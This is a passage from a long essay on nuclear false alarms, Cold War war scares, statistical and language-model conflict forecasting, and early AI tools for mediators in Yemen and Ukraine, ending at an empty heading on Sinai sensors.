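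### A faulty chip, June 1980

On 28 May 1980 a screen at SAC falsely showed 2,020 incoming missiles for six seconds, while one at the Pentagon's alternate command post in Maryland showed 9,000. Nobody raised an alert. Six days later false missiles appeared again and stayed on the screens longer. The times below come from a 2023 reconstruction by the analyst Pavel Podvig for Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, his research project on Russia's arsenal. His official sources disagree about some details.

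| 3 June, Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200 |
| 2:27 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 2:31 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon convenes a missile display conference, the lowest level of emergency call |
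| 2:40 | NORAD judges the data false |
| 2:49 | The Pentagon moves up to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:57 | The conference ends |
| 2:58 | SAC ends its alert |

NORAD had found no sign of an attack after three minutes, but the alert lasted 33 minutes. The next day, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, told him in *Missile Warning Incident* (1980) that nobody yet knew what had put the numbers on the screens.

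*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Senators Hart and Goldwater, 1980) traced the fault to a device that prepared NORAD's messages for transmission. To check that its lines were open, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A failing 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so they showed nothing wrong, and NORAD could not see what it was sending to the other command posts.

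Officers told the inquiry that they had decided within minutes that the 1980 data were false because the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and the command posts were receiving different numbers. The last two checks worked because the fault was random. The simulated attack of 1979 had looked plausible enough to puzzle NORAD's staff, who depended much more on the sensors to recognize that it was false. A language model's mistaken summary would probably resemble the 1979 data more than the 1980 data, because it would be coherent and could reach every command post in the same words.

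Podvig asks why the alert went on so long if everyone knew it was false. Hart and Goldwater explain that the Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference automatically set off further precautions, including the launch of the Pacific aircraft. On 6 June NORAD reran the faulty set-up to find the error, and the false missile warnings came back. SAC's crews started their engines again, and SAC took 17 minutes to stand down, although NORAD had rejected the data in about three. Podvig concludes that a human in the loop guarantees little when procedures push people to respond. He imagines a sophisticated algorithm's assessment in place of the random numbers. Calling NORAD might not help if NORAD did not know how the software had reached that assessment.

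The repairs gave people more information to compare. NORAD installed a screen showing its outgoing messages and changed the format of the line test. The command posts opened permanent telephone circuits. SAC's duty officer had been instructed to alert crews at any sign of attack. Now, under most conditions, the officer first had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data.

Officials and researchers who studied the alarms disagree about how dangerous they were. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had in no way been close to starting a nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly at each step and starting engines was a reversible precaution. After the June alarms, the Defense Department said it was confident that human safeguards would catch all false alerts. GAO auditors testified in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".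 The political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, argues that the same faults could have had worse results during a political crisis or at the same moment as a Soviet missile test. Such a coincidence was possible, since in March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four missiles from a submarine in a training exercise, and the apparent path of one was enough by itself to cause a threat assessment conference.

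Most false alarms were routine. Between January 1979 and June 1980, the command posts held 3,703 routine missile display conferences and another 147 to evaluate possible threats to North America. Four events led to a threat assessment conference, and none led to a missile attack conference with the president. In the Defense Department's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that repeated false alarms must not cause people to ignore a real one.

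The best-known story from these years is also the least certain. Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, wrote in his memoirs that William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to report 2,200. According to Gates, Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when a third call informed him that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, while Podvig links it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits the hour better, and the false counts that night, 200 submarine-launched missiles and 2,020 intercontinental ones, are close to Gates's numbers. If the story is roughly accurate, the safeguards worked more slowly than the memos suggest, because an unconfirmed warning nearly reached the president as a recommendation to retaliate.

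### One sensor and a few missiles: 1983 and 1995

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). A satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. An alert went automatically to the general staff. In less than five minutes, Petrov judged the report false, largely on a guess, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. The satellites had probably picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

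Unlike the American officers, Petrov had no second sensor that could contradict the first within a minute. Soviet ground radars could detect a missile only when it rose above the horizon, minutes later, so the lack of a radar detection was at first little evidence of a false alarm. He relied on what he knew about American strategy and the satellites. He later said that the United States would start a nuclear war with a barrage, not five missiles, Physics Today reports. He also distrusted the satellite system, with good reason. He was a software engineer who spent most of his time adjusting its programs, and the Soviet Union had put it into service in late 1982 before it was fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). An operator who knew only that the screen showed a launch would have had less reason to doubt the warning.

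The popular story that Petrov saved the world probably overstates his role. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022) warns that such episodes acquire convenient narratives, and Podvig thinks it unlikely that Petrov alone prevented a strike. The alarm had already reached the general staff, and any launch would have needed decisions by people above him. Petrov's judgement may have made those decisions easier, but no public record shows what his superiors would have done without it.

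On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from the Norwegian coast to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia by letter weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews, and to them the rocket's early flight looked like that of a missile from an American submarine. Petrov's reasoning that a real attack would involve many missiles could not rule out an attack this time, because a single warhead exploding high above Russia could blind its radars before a larger attack. Within minutes the radars showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

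President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, which connects the president to his commanders, for the first time. Much of the case for calling this a near miss rests on that statement, but Yeltsin was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya and had reasons to want to look in control. Better radar software would not have solved the underlying problem unless someone had also entered the Norwegian notice into it.

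### Operation RYAN and Able Archer

The KGB, the Soviet security service, also looked for signs that an attack was being prepared, long before any launch. In 1981 its chairman, Yuri Andropov, told his officers that their main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike, according to a speech that the National Security Archive (2018) published from Ukrainian files. This led to Operation RYAN, named from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. KGB officers abroad reported on such things as how many lights were on at night in defence ministries and whether governments were stockpiling blood. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that he and his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming but sent the reports because Moscow wanted them. Moscow could then mistake reports produced to meet its own demands for evidence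 of a planned attack.

The KGB also used a computer model to compare Soviet and American power. According to a 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the model used about 40,000 weighted factors, with many of the weights based on what had mattered in the Second World War. It set American power at 100, and its designers considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 or above. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to about 45. The model measured strength and could not show whether the United States intended to attack, but a Soviet leader who already feared a first strike could read a falling score as a sign that one was becoming more likely.

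In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet forces took unusual precautions. American intelligence saw that Soviet aircraft had stopped flying, which had several innocent explanations. Nukewatch's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* quotes Leonard Perroots, then the intelligence chief of US air forces in Europe, recalling that the halt had already lasted a week when photographs on 9 November showed fully armed fighters on alert at a base in East Germany. Perroots advised against raising the American alert in response, without knowing how far the Soviet preparations went. With faster and more complete warning, his superiors might have matched the Soviet alert, which Soviet officers might have taken as confirmation of their fears.

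Historians still dispute how close the 1983 scare came to war. The 1990 review concluded that the United States may have "placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger" without meaning to, according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). Its evidence includes a Soviet alert that began and ended with the exercise. Fritz Ermarth, who wrote the CIA's early assessments of the scare, says in The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare* that this judgement relies on hindsight and that the claim that the world came closer to war is greatly exaggerated. The historian Simon Miles goes further, arguing in a 2020 article based on the archives of former Warsaw Pact states that RYAN was nowhere near operational in November 1983 and that the Soviet side watched Able Archer calmly.

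Part of the disagreement is about how to interpret an alert. A government that puts the chance of attack at one in a hundred may still arm some aircraft as a precaution, so armed fighters in East Germany do not show that Soviet leaders were about to strike. Top-level Soviet documents could settle more of the question, but many remain closed. It is clearer that some Soviet intelligence officers, commanders and Politburo members feared a Western first strike in 1983, and that American analysts underestimated this fear. Learning that Soviet leaders might really be so afraid helped convince President Ronald Reagan to pursue diplomacy more actively.

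### USS Vincennes: accurate data, wrong report

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, then the US Navy's most advanced system for tracking aircraft and directing missiles. Its crew was fighting Iranian gunboats and had received warnings of possible air attacks when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. The captain fired about seven minutes after take-off.

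That day the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Admiral William Crowe, told reporters that the aircraft had been descending towards the ship outside the civilian air corridor. The Navy's own investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had correctly recorded the airliner climbing steadily inside the corridor and its transponder, the device that identifies an aircraft to radar, sending a civilian code.

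An operator in the crew had announced a military code of the kind that Iranian F-14 fighters used. The investigators thought he had probably picked it up from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because he had left his equipment pointing at the airport after the airliner moved on. Once the crew had labelled the aircraft an F-14, others called out that it was descending and speeding up. The investigators attributed these reports to stress and an unconscious effort to fit the data to an expected attack, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides, which also tracked the aircraft, judged that it was no threat.

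Later accounts put more of the blame on the equipment and the mission. The large screens did not show altitude, so operators had to read it from a small display and work out whether the number was rising or falling. Some analysts also point out that the ship's software had changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to another aircraft, which was descending, so anyone who asked about the old number would have received data on the other aircraft. In 1992 Crowe acknowledged that the Vincennes had been inside Iranian waters, which the Navy had not made public in 1988.

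An officer who followed Aegis's altitude readings that morning would have been right, so this case counts against the idea that a human check always improves on a machine. But the captain was under fire, had a few minutes to decide, and received the readings through other people, so a more accurate sensor would not have changed what he heard.

### Two countries in one warning room

As the year 2000 approached, engineers feared that computers storing years as two digits would fail at midnight on 31 December. American and Russian officials worried that a blank or wrong warning screen might look like an attack. They set up the Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado. From late December until mid-January, about twenty Russian officers sat there beside American officers and watched data from American sensors. The Russians had direct telephone lines to Moscow,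 so if a Russian screen had shown missiles, its operators could have asked the Russian officers in Colorado what American satellites had detected.

The idea resembles SAC's comparison of NORAD's data with direct sensor data, except that the second source belonged to the rival. That makes it more independent, though Russia also had to trust that the United States was not filtering the data. Russian officers in the room could also answer American questions, for instance when American sensors detected several short-range missiles that Russia fired at Chechnya around New Year.

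Neither country's warning system suffered a serious failure that night, so the centre never had to stop a false alarm. But it showed that two nuclear rivals could share warning data for a few weeks, during the war in Chechnya and less than a year after NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia damaged relations. In June 2000 Presidents Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to open a permanent centre in Moscow, which is the nearest precedent for current proposals to share warnings. The permanent centre never opened, partly because the two governments could not agree on who would pay taxes and bear liability for the work.

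## Forecasting tests: how well models predict armed conflict

Most of those alarms concerned attacks that were supposedly minutes away, and researchers have only a few such alarms to study. Conflict forecasts cover the weeks or months ahead, and forecasters issue them for every country every month, so within a few years researchers can compare thousands of predictions with events. But most of the conflicts in these forecasts are civil wars and insurgencies, not confrontations like the one between Blue and Red.

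### From event reports to a forecast

The best-documented system is ViEWS (the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System), which Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) run together. Its death counts come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, whose staff use news and other reports to record where and when people died in fighting that involved at least one government. ViEWS adds up these deaths by month for each country and, in Africa and the Middle East, also for squares of land about 55 km across. Each row of the resulting data covers one country or square in one month and contains the death count and about 100 predictors, such as past violence, infant mortality and measures of democracy.

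A program then searches the rows from 1990 onwards for combinations of predictors that tended to precede deaths by some months. Many of these programs combine the answers of hundreds of decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions such as "did more than 25 people die here in the past six months?" *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) describes a model that works in two steps. One set of trees estimates the chance that anyone will die in a given square in a given month. Another set, trained only on months with deaths, estimates how many people will die if anyone does. If the first step gives a 30 percent chance, the forecast is a list of 1,000 possible outcomes, of which 700 are zeros and 300 come from the second step. A user can then work out the chance of, say, more than 100 deaths from this list.

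A forecast that gives only the expected number of deaths can hide the risk of war. A 60 percent chance of two deaths and a 1 percent chance of 120 deaths both give an expected 1.2 deaths, but only the second suggests that a war might start. For this reason Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024), in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*, asked competing research teams to submit ranges of outcomes.

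ACLED, an organisation that collects data on political violence, produces the Conflict Alert System (CAST), which predicts the number of battles, explosions and attacks on civilians rather than the number of deaths. Every week it publishes forecasts for each province and country over the next six four-week periods. According to ACLED's *CAST methodology*, the system also uses decision trees, adjusts the provincial forecasts to add up to the national one, and bases its high and low scenarios on the size of its past errors. ACLED publishes accuracy metrics for its earlier forecasts, but the methodology does not compare CAST with a simple baseline. ViEWS has published such comparisons several times.

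### Competing with the assumption that nothing changes

The usual baseline for conflict forecasts is the assumption that next month will resemble this month. It requires no knowledge of politics but is hard to beat, because most peaceful countries stay peaceful and most wars continue. In the first ViEWS competition, teams forecast changes in the number of conflict deaths in Africa from October 2020 to March 2021. Hegre and colleagues report that most of the models did worse on common measures than always predicting no change.

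Entrants in the second competition forecast the number of deaths itself. The main score works like an average error, so lower is better. For a single-number forecast, the score is the number of deaths it missed by. A forecast that gives a range of outcomes scores better the more probability it puts close to the true figure. Before the main forecasting period began, Hegre and colleagues scored some simple rules on past years, using data up to the previous October to predict each calendar year.

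| Year | No deaths anywhere | October's deaths repeat every month | Each of the last 12 months equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 24.1 | 20.2 | 14.5 |
| 2019 | 23.0 | 9.5 | 9.2 |
| 2020 | 32.0 | 23.7 | 21.3 |
| 2021 | 87.3 | 85.6 | 76.9 |
| 2022 | 121.0 | 131.0 | 124.0 |
| 2023 | 53.5 | 679.0 | 50.4 |
| All years | 56.8 | 158.2 | 49.4 |

These are average scores per country per month. In 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine, predicting zero deaths everywhere scored better than both rules that used recent history. The score of 679 in 2023 probably reflects the war in Tigray in northern Ethiopia. October 2022 was one of the war's deadliest months, and a truce followed in early November, but the rule predicted October's death toll for every month of 2023.

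The competing teams had difficulty beating the rule in the last column, which ViEWS calls "Conflictology". They submitted forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025 before those months began, so no model could have learned the outcomes. In February 2025, with several months of the period left, PRIO reported that Conflictology was leading at both the country and the local level.

In tests on earlier years, the main model in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* did beat the simple rules at the local level. Its error was 10 percent below that of the best simple rule in 2018, 5 percent below in 2019 and 4 percent below in 2020. In 2021, when deaths rose sharply, its error was less than half a percent lower. Like other forecasting systems, the model was better at predicting where people would die than when.

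The models do better on other measures. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) compares the 2020 version of ViEWS and a newer system, HydraNet, with a no-change rule. Both systems clearly beat the rule on most measures, including one that rewards ranking dangerous places above safe ones, but the result was closer on the Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities. A few very deadly wars dominate any average error in deaths but have much less effect on a ranking. ViEWS can therefore be a useful guide to which places are most dangerous and still miss a sudden change in a war. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) finds that ViEWS predicts too few deaths when violence more than triples.

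HydraNet ranked places by conflict risk more accurately than the 2020 version of ViEWS, although it uses only the pattern of past violence and no political or economic data. Much of these models' predictive accuracy therefore seems to come from the location of recent fighting, which is little help in forecasting conflict in a country that has been at peace.

### The hard problem

In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, Mueller and Rauh (2022) call this difficulty the "hard problem." Outbreaks in previously peaceful countries are rare, so most alarms about them are false, as with Blue's attack sensor. The table below uses invented numbers to compare a model's alarms in countries at peace and countries at war. In both groups, the model detects 80 percent of the months with fighting and gives a false alarm in 10 percent of the months without.

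| | Countries at peace | Countries at war |
|---|---|---|
| Months examined | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Months with fighting | 10 | 800 |
| Hits | 8 | 640 |
| Missed | 2 | 160 |
| False alarms | 99 | 20 |
| Alarms that are right | 7% | 97% |

The model performs equally well in both columns, but in peaceful countries 13 of every 14 alarms are false. A rule that always predicts peace would be wrong about the peaceful countries only 10 times in 1,000, compared with 101 times for the model, even though the rule misses every outbreak. *The geometry of conflict* argues that predicting an outbreak offers little benefit to a model trained to minimise its average error, because the likely penalty for being wrong is too high. The paper's own model forecasts no violence in places without deaths in the previous 12 months.

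In one example from *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, the model put the chance of any deaths in a part of Cameroon near the Nigerian border below 1 percent, but many people died there. Many of the model's false alarms were in quiet places next to active fighting.

Mueller and Rauh look for earlier signs of conflict in the news, where tension may show up before anyone is killed. They use software to sort more than four million newspaper articles into topics, and feed the changing mix of topics in each country into a set of decision trees to estimate the risk of conflict. They then use these estimates in a simple model of a decision-maker trying to prevent conflicts.

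How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what people do in response. Suppose that a mediation mission costs $5 million and has a one in ten chance of preventing a war if it arrives in time, and that a war costs $10 billion. Sending a mission after all 107 alarms in the first column would cost $535 million and prevent 0.8 wars on average, saving $8 billion, so the forecasts would be well worth acting on even though most of the alarms are false. But if the response were to put troops on alert, a neighbour might mistake any of the 99 false alarms for preparations to attack. Forecasts of this quality are therefore more useful to aid agencies and mediators than to military staffs.

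### Language models as forecasters

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about politics and history, and they can use information that ViEWS's table leaves out, such as a speech or a rumour. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) tested GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, on five countries. For each month, the model had to choose between escalation, de-escalation, stable conflict and peace. Using only what it had learned in training, its accuracy was 75 percent for Sudan, 47 percent for Iran, 41 percent for Israel, 27 percent for Ethiopia and 17 percent for Somalia. Random guessing would be right about 25 percent of the time. The Sudan result is less impressive than it looks, because the model's other scores there are exactly what it would get by choosing the same label every month. When the researchers also gave GPT-4 retrieved information, its accuracy stayed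 the same for Ethiopia and fell for the other four countries.

*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) found the same pattern in two other models, which also had to answer from memory. In seven countries it classes as under-covered, including Yemen and South Sudan, Meta's Llama 3.3 predicted escalation in all 210 cases, but violence escalated in only 53. OpenAI's GPT-4o missed every escalation in the four countries with the heaviest coverage. Llama scored higher than GPT-4o in the under-covered countries on a common measure that combines hits and false alarms, although predicting escalation every time is useless as a warning. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the newest ones may do much better.

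A model's training data may also include the outcome it is asked to forecast. According to *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026), telling a model to pretend that it doesn't know the outcome does not reliably work. Questions about events that have not yet happened avoid this problem. On ForecastBench, which uses such questions, language models did substantially worse than expert human forecasters in 2024. In a contest run by the forecasting site Metaculus in the second quarter of 2025, a team of ten professional forecasters clearly beat the ten best bots, and the gap showed no clear sign of narrowing over the previous year. That summer, however, an AI system from the British start-up Mantic finished among the top ten in a contest open to people. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* also cites research showing that language models revise their forecasts too little when new evidence arrives,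 which would be a serious fault in a crisis.

Few of the questions in these tests concern war between states. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes the conflict questions in ForecastBench, which ask whether a type of event in one country, such as protests in Sri Lanka, will become more frequent over 30 days. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026) tests the harder task of predicting whether deaths over the next 14 days will exceed 130 percent of their recent level. But its 310 main test cases come from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine. All five already had armed conflicts, and only Ukraine was in a full-scale war with another state.

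Wars between states are so rare that nearly every forecasting question about them would resolve as "no", so writing more of these questions would not solve the problem quickly. A forecaster who always gave a probability of 1 percent would score very well for years, and the scores would not show whether that forecaster could predict a real invasion.

### Days of warning in a US exercise

The US military has made a much bolder claim about warning time. Between December 2020 and July 2021, US Northern Command (NORTHCOM), which defends North America, ran three Global Information Dominance Experiments. According to NORTHCOM, the first was a digital tabletop exercise to develop AI-based alerts about the movements of major rivals' forces. FedScoop's *Northern Command using data platform to better detect incoming threats* reports that the second added live tests of data sharing, and the third expanded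 both the sharing and the warning systems. Representatives of all 11 US combatant commands took part in the third, which simulated a rival such as China or Russia threatening a supply route like the Panama Canal.

General Glen VanHerck, who led NORTHCOM, told reporters that "the ability to see days in advance creates decision space", according to The Watch, the command's magazine. He said this gave commanders options to deter and, in a crisis, to de-escalate. Defense One's *AI Gives ‘Days of Advanced’ Warning in Recent NORTHCOM Networked Warfare Experiment* (2021) reports that in some cases the tools cut the commander's decision cycle from days to minutes.

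VanHerck described the extra days and the faster cycle as benefits, and for a commander they are. In a crisis, though, the extra days would give Blue's leaders more time to think, while Blue's faster cycle would leave Red's leaders less.

NORTHCOM does not appear to have published any test of the claim. A useful test would report how many real movements the software detected, how many days ahead of human analysts it detected them, how many it missed, and how many of its alerts were false alarms. The number of false alarms matters most, for the same reason as in the table above. An exercise is a poor way to measure it, since the organisers usually write a threat into the scenario. The experiments may well have shown that commands could share data faster than before, which is valuable but is little evidence of accuracy.

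### The warnings before the invasion of Ukraine

Leaders received accurate warning of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine months ahead. In early December 2021, US officials told reporters that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops, possibly early in the new year. In early February they said that Russia had prepared to stage and film a fake Ukrainian attack as a pretext. On 11 February the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, urged Americans to leave Ukraine within 48 hours, and a week later President Joe Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to invade. Russia attacked on 24 February.

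The United States relied on secret intelligence and human analysts rather than a statistical model of conflict. Its warnings were about as good as any forecasting tool could provide, but they did not prevent the war.

Several allies saw the same troops but were not convinced that Russia would invade. France's military chief, General Thierry Burkhard, said afterwards that French intelligence had expected the toll of conquering Ukraine to deter Putin. The French were largely right about the toll but misjudged what Putin believed, which satellite images of tanks could not show.

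The warnings also went mainly to people who were not planning a war. Putin already knew his own intentions. His mistake was to expect Ukraine to collapse quickly, and he had little reason to believe Western governments that told him otherwise. As with Russia's view of Japan in 1904, the better information did not go to the side with the dangerous false belief. Many US officials also expected Kyiv to fall within days. A better forecast of Ukraine's resistance might have mattered more than a better forecast of the invasion, if Putin had believed it.

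The warnings did not prevent the war, but they had other uses. Britain flew anti-tank weapons to Ukraine in January, and Western governments prepared sanctions. Advance publicity made Russia's pretexts less convincing. These measures affected how the war went, and perhaps Russia's expectations of the next one.

### Whether forecasts change decisions

Governments and aid agencies consult conflict forecasts. PRIO's *Annual Narrative Project Report* (2026), which covers 2025, names the British, German and Canadian governments among the users of ViEWS. It also reports that over 2,300 users downloaded ViEWS data more than 5,500 times from a United Nations platform that year. But PRIO says that users rarely explain what they do with the forecasts, because the subject is politically sensitive, and that it has "no means to ascertain" which decisions result. PRIO wrote the report for a funder that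 had asked for examples of impact, so it had a strong reason to mention any it knew of.

Hegre and colleagues think it is more realistic for organisations to use forecasts to limit the consequences of violence than to prevent it. For example, an organisation can send food early to a region where fighting is likely without having to persuade an armed group to stop.

Measuring prevention is harder, because successful prevention looks like a false alarm. If ViEWS gave a country a 40 percent chance of serious violence, mediators went there and nothing happened, nobody could say whether the mediators had prevented violence or there would have been none anyway. Researchers would need to compare many similar cases, some in which people acted on the forecast and some in which they did not.

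PRIO is helping the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization develop a fund that may eventually allow such a comparison. The fund would release money when a conflict index crosses a set level, so that help arrives before a food crisis. It had not launched by the time of PRIO's report. If it launches, researchers could compare places just above the trigger level with places just below it, which they can't do while each government decides in private how much weight to give a forecast.

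## Field trials in peace work: mediation, ceasefires and verification

Forecasters can test a model on old wars without involving the combatants. Some mediators and ceasefire monitors have used analysis tools on live disputes, or on records from them. Only the monitors have used such tools for years at a time, in the Sinai desert and eastern Ukraine, and they relied mostly on people to interpret the sensor data. AI tools for mediators are still close to prototypes.

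### Sorting the records of the Yemen talks

Mediators in long conflicts collect more notes than they have time to reread. In 2018 and 2019, a mediation team supporting the UN envoy to Yemen held 14 informal dialogue sessions with Yemeni political groups. A notetaker recorded in Arabic what each representative argued, and a translator turned the notes into 177,789 English words. Arana-Catania, van Lier and Procter (2022) built several tools to analyse the notes and met the mediators every two weeks to discuss progress. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that promotes democracy, paid for the work and supplied the notes.

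The first tool sorted each comment into one or more of 18 issues that the mediators had defined, such as natural resources or the status of the south. The researchers and mediators chose keywords for each issue, and the tool looked for comments containing those words or related ones. It identified related words using word vectors, which are lists of numbers learned from a large body of text. Words used in similar contexts get similar numbers, so a search for "State Institutions" also found comments about ministries and districts. Sorting by hand had previously taken several researchers weeks. A second tool had no predefined issues and looked for groups of words that tended to occur together. It picked out subjects that the mediators had not listed separately, including disarmament and the role of the UN.

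The study gives no accuracy score for either tool. To calculate one, people would have had to label a sample of comments without seeing the software's answers. Instead, the mediators looked through the results and found them adequate. Their leader said the second tool's output "generally matched how we understood things to be at the time". This is reassuring, but the output of a tool that told them nothing new would also have matched. The researchers accept that the software may sort comments less precisely than a person. It had trouble separating closely related issues, such as the proposed national body and the government of national unity.

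A third tool was meant to show whether the parties were moving closer together. It used BERT, an early language model from Google, to convert what each of the four main parties had said about an issue into a point in an abstract space, then measured the distances between the points. The researchers found that changing 10 percent of a party's text moved its point by about as much as the distance between parties, so the measured distances were within the margin of error.

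Averaging over more words also makes any two texts look more alike. The researchers showed this with simpler word vectors on two unrelated books, a collection of G. K. Chesterton's detective stories and Walt Whitman's poems, and they expect the same of BERT. Discussion per issue roughly doubled between 2018 and 2019, so some of the convergence the tool showed between the parties over that period may just reflect longer notes. The researchers recommend checking it against the transcripts.

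Even a precise measure of the distance between the parties would reflect only what they said. The study warns that negotiators posture and hide their real interests, as Fearon's account of bargaining would predict.

The talks were suspended at about the time the project ended, so the mediators never used the tools on new sessions, but they did show the charts to outsiders. Staff in the UN envoy's office were most interested in the colour-coded maps of distances between parties, and a mediation unit at the Foreign Office saw a possible way to measure whether the mediators had an impact. That use is worrying because it depends on the least reliable of the tools, and a funder who relied on it might reward mediators for longer transcripts.

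Confidentiality limits this kind of research. The researchers did not have permission to publish the notes, so nobody outside the project can check the results. They chose software light enough to run on the mediators' own computers, which would also let a team keep its notes off a company's servers. The mediators came to trust the tools through regular meetings where they could ask how a result was produced, and the researchers do not know whether that trust would last without the meetings.

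Other mediators have similar concerns. *AI and the Future of Mediation*, by Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds, reports on a workshop of more than 45 mediators and technology experts, whose main worries about AI were trust, confidentiality and misrepresentation. The paper recommends starting with a narrow pilot of a scenario-simulation tool. In October 2025 the Finnish mediation organisation CMI co-hosted a workshop on a code of conduct for AI in peacebuilding (CMI, 2025), so the profession is still working out its basic rules for AI.

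### Drafting a peace for Ukraine

A mediator's notes are secret, but most signed peace agreements are public. In early 2025 researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gave a language model 333 agreements from 1989 to 2018 and 79 news articles about possible talks on Ukraine. CSIS's *Machine Learning Meets War Termination* describes the method, called retrieval-augmented generation. Software searches the documents for passages relevant to a question, and the model bases its answer on those passages instead of relying only on its training.

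The researchers first asked the model what past agreements had in common, then what the articles said about Ukraine and what might block a deal. Finally, they asked for three draft agreements of increasing ambition. The most modest required Russia to withdraw its forces from Ukraine, which Russia had no intention of doing. The most ambitious included a mutual defence pact between Ukraine and Russia. When the researchers asked for a version closer to Ukraine's interests, the model produced one in which Ukraine would stay non-aligned but could later join NATO.

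The defence pact may have come from the choice of documents, since most agreements since 1989 ended civil wars, after which former enemies often serve in the same army. CSIS also notes that the model's general findings, such as the importance of security guarantees, match academic research on how wars end. This is weak confirmation, because much of that research was probably in the model's training data. The researchers found the drafts vague about how to monitor a ceasefire or verify compliance.

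CSIS also built a tool for people taking part in the talks. According to The Economist's *AI models could help negotiators secure peace deals*, the Ukraine-Russia Peace Agreement Simulator draws on 374 peace agreements and ceasefires, a questionnaire for specialists, and data from 45 experts who played a negotiation game. A user enters preferences on territory, security, justice and the economy. The software drafts an agreement and scores each part from one to ten for how acceptable it would be to Russia, Ukraine, the United States and Europe. CSIS gave the simulator to government negotiators from all of these except Russia. Neither CSIS nor The Economist reports what the negotiators did with it.

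CSIS's *What Could a Trump Peace Plan in Ukraine Look Like?* describes a related exercise in which the researchers told GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to answer survey questions as if it were each national leader. They asked each question 1,000 times, averaged the answers and compared them with those of human experts. Both sets of answers ruled out NATO membership for now. The model's answers portrayed Moscow as much less flexible on Ukraine's rearmament than the experts' answers did. They also portrayed Western commercial access to Ukrainian resources as close to unacceptable to Moscow, although Washington was then trying to make such access part of a deal. Averaging 1,000 answers evens out random variation but doesn't correct any slant in the news articles the model worked from. Nobody knows yet whether the experts or the model were closer to the real positions.

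A model that relies on published text may also favour the side that publishes more. None of these exercises tested for this, but a different CSIS test found uneven advice. Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds report in *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* that eight language models all gave more escalatory advice to the United States, Britain and France than to China and Russia. Governments on opposite sides of a dispute could therefore get different advice from the same software.

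CSIS's standard for a good draft also favored one side. It warns that without careful instructions the model may settle on compromises that suit neither American nor Ukrainian interests. That concern is reasonable for a negotiator on one side, but a mediator who used a tool built to address it would lose the other side's trust.

Arana-Catania and colleagues mention that in Libya, UN officials used software from Remesh, an American start-up, to hold online conversations with large groups of people and bring their views into the negotiations. This let people outside the formal talks contribute, though only if they were online and willing to take part.

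### Sensors in the Sinai

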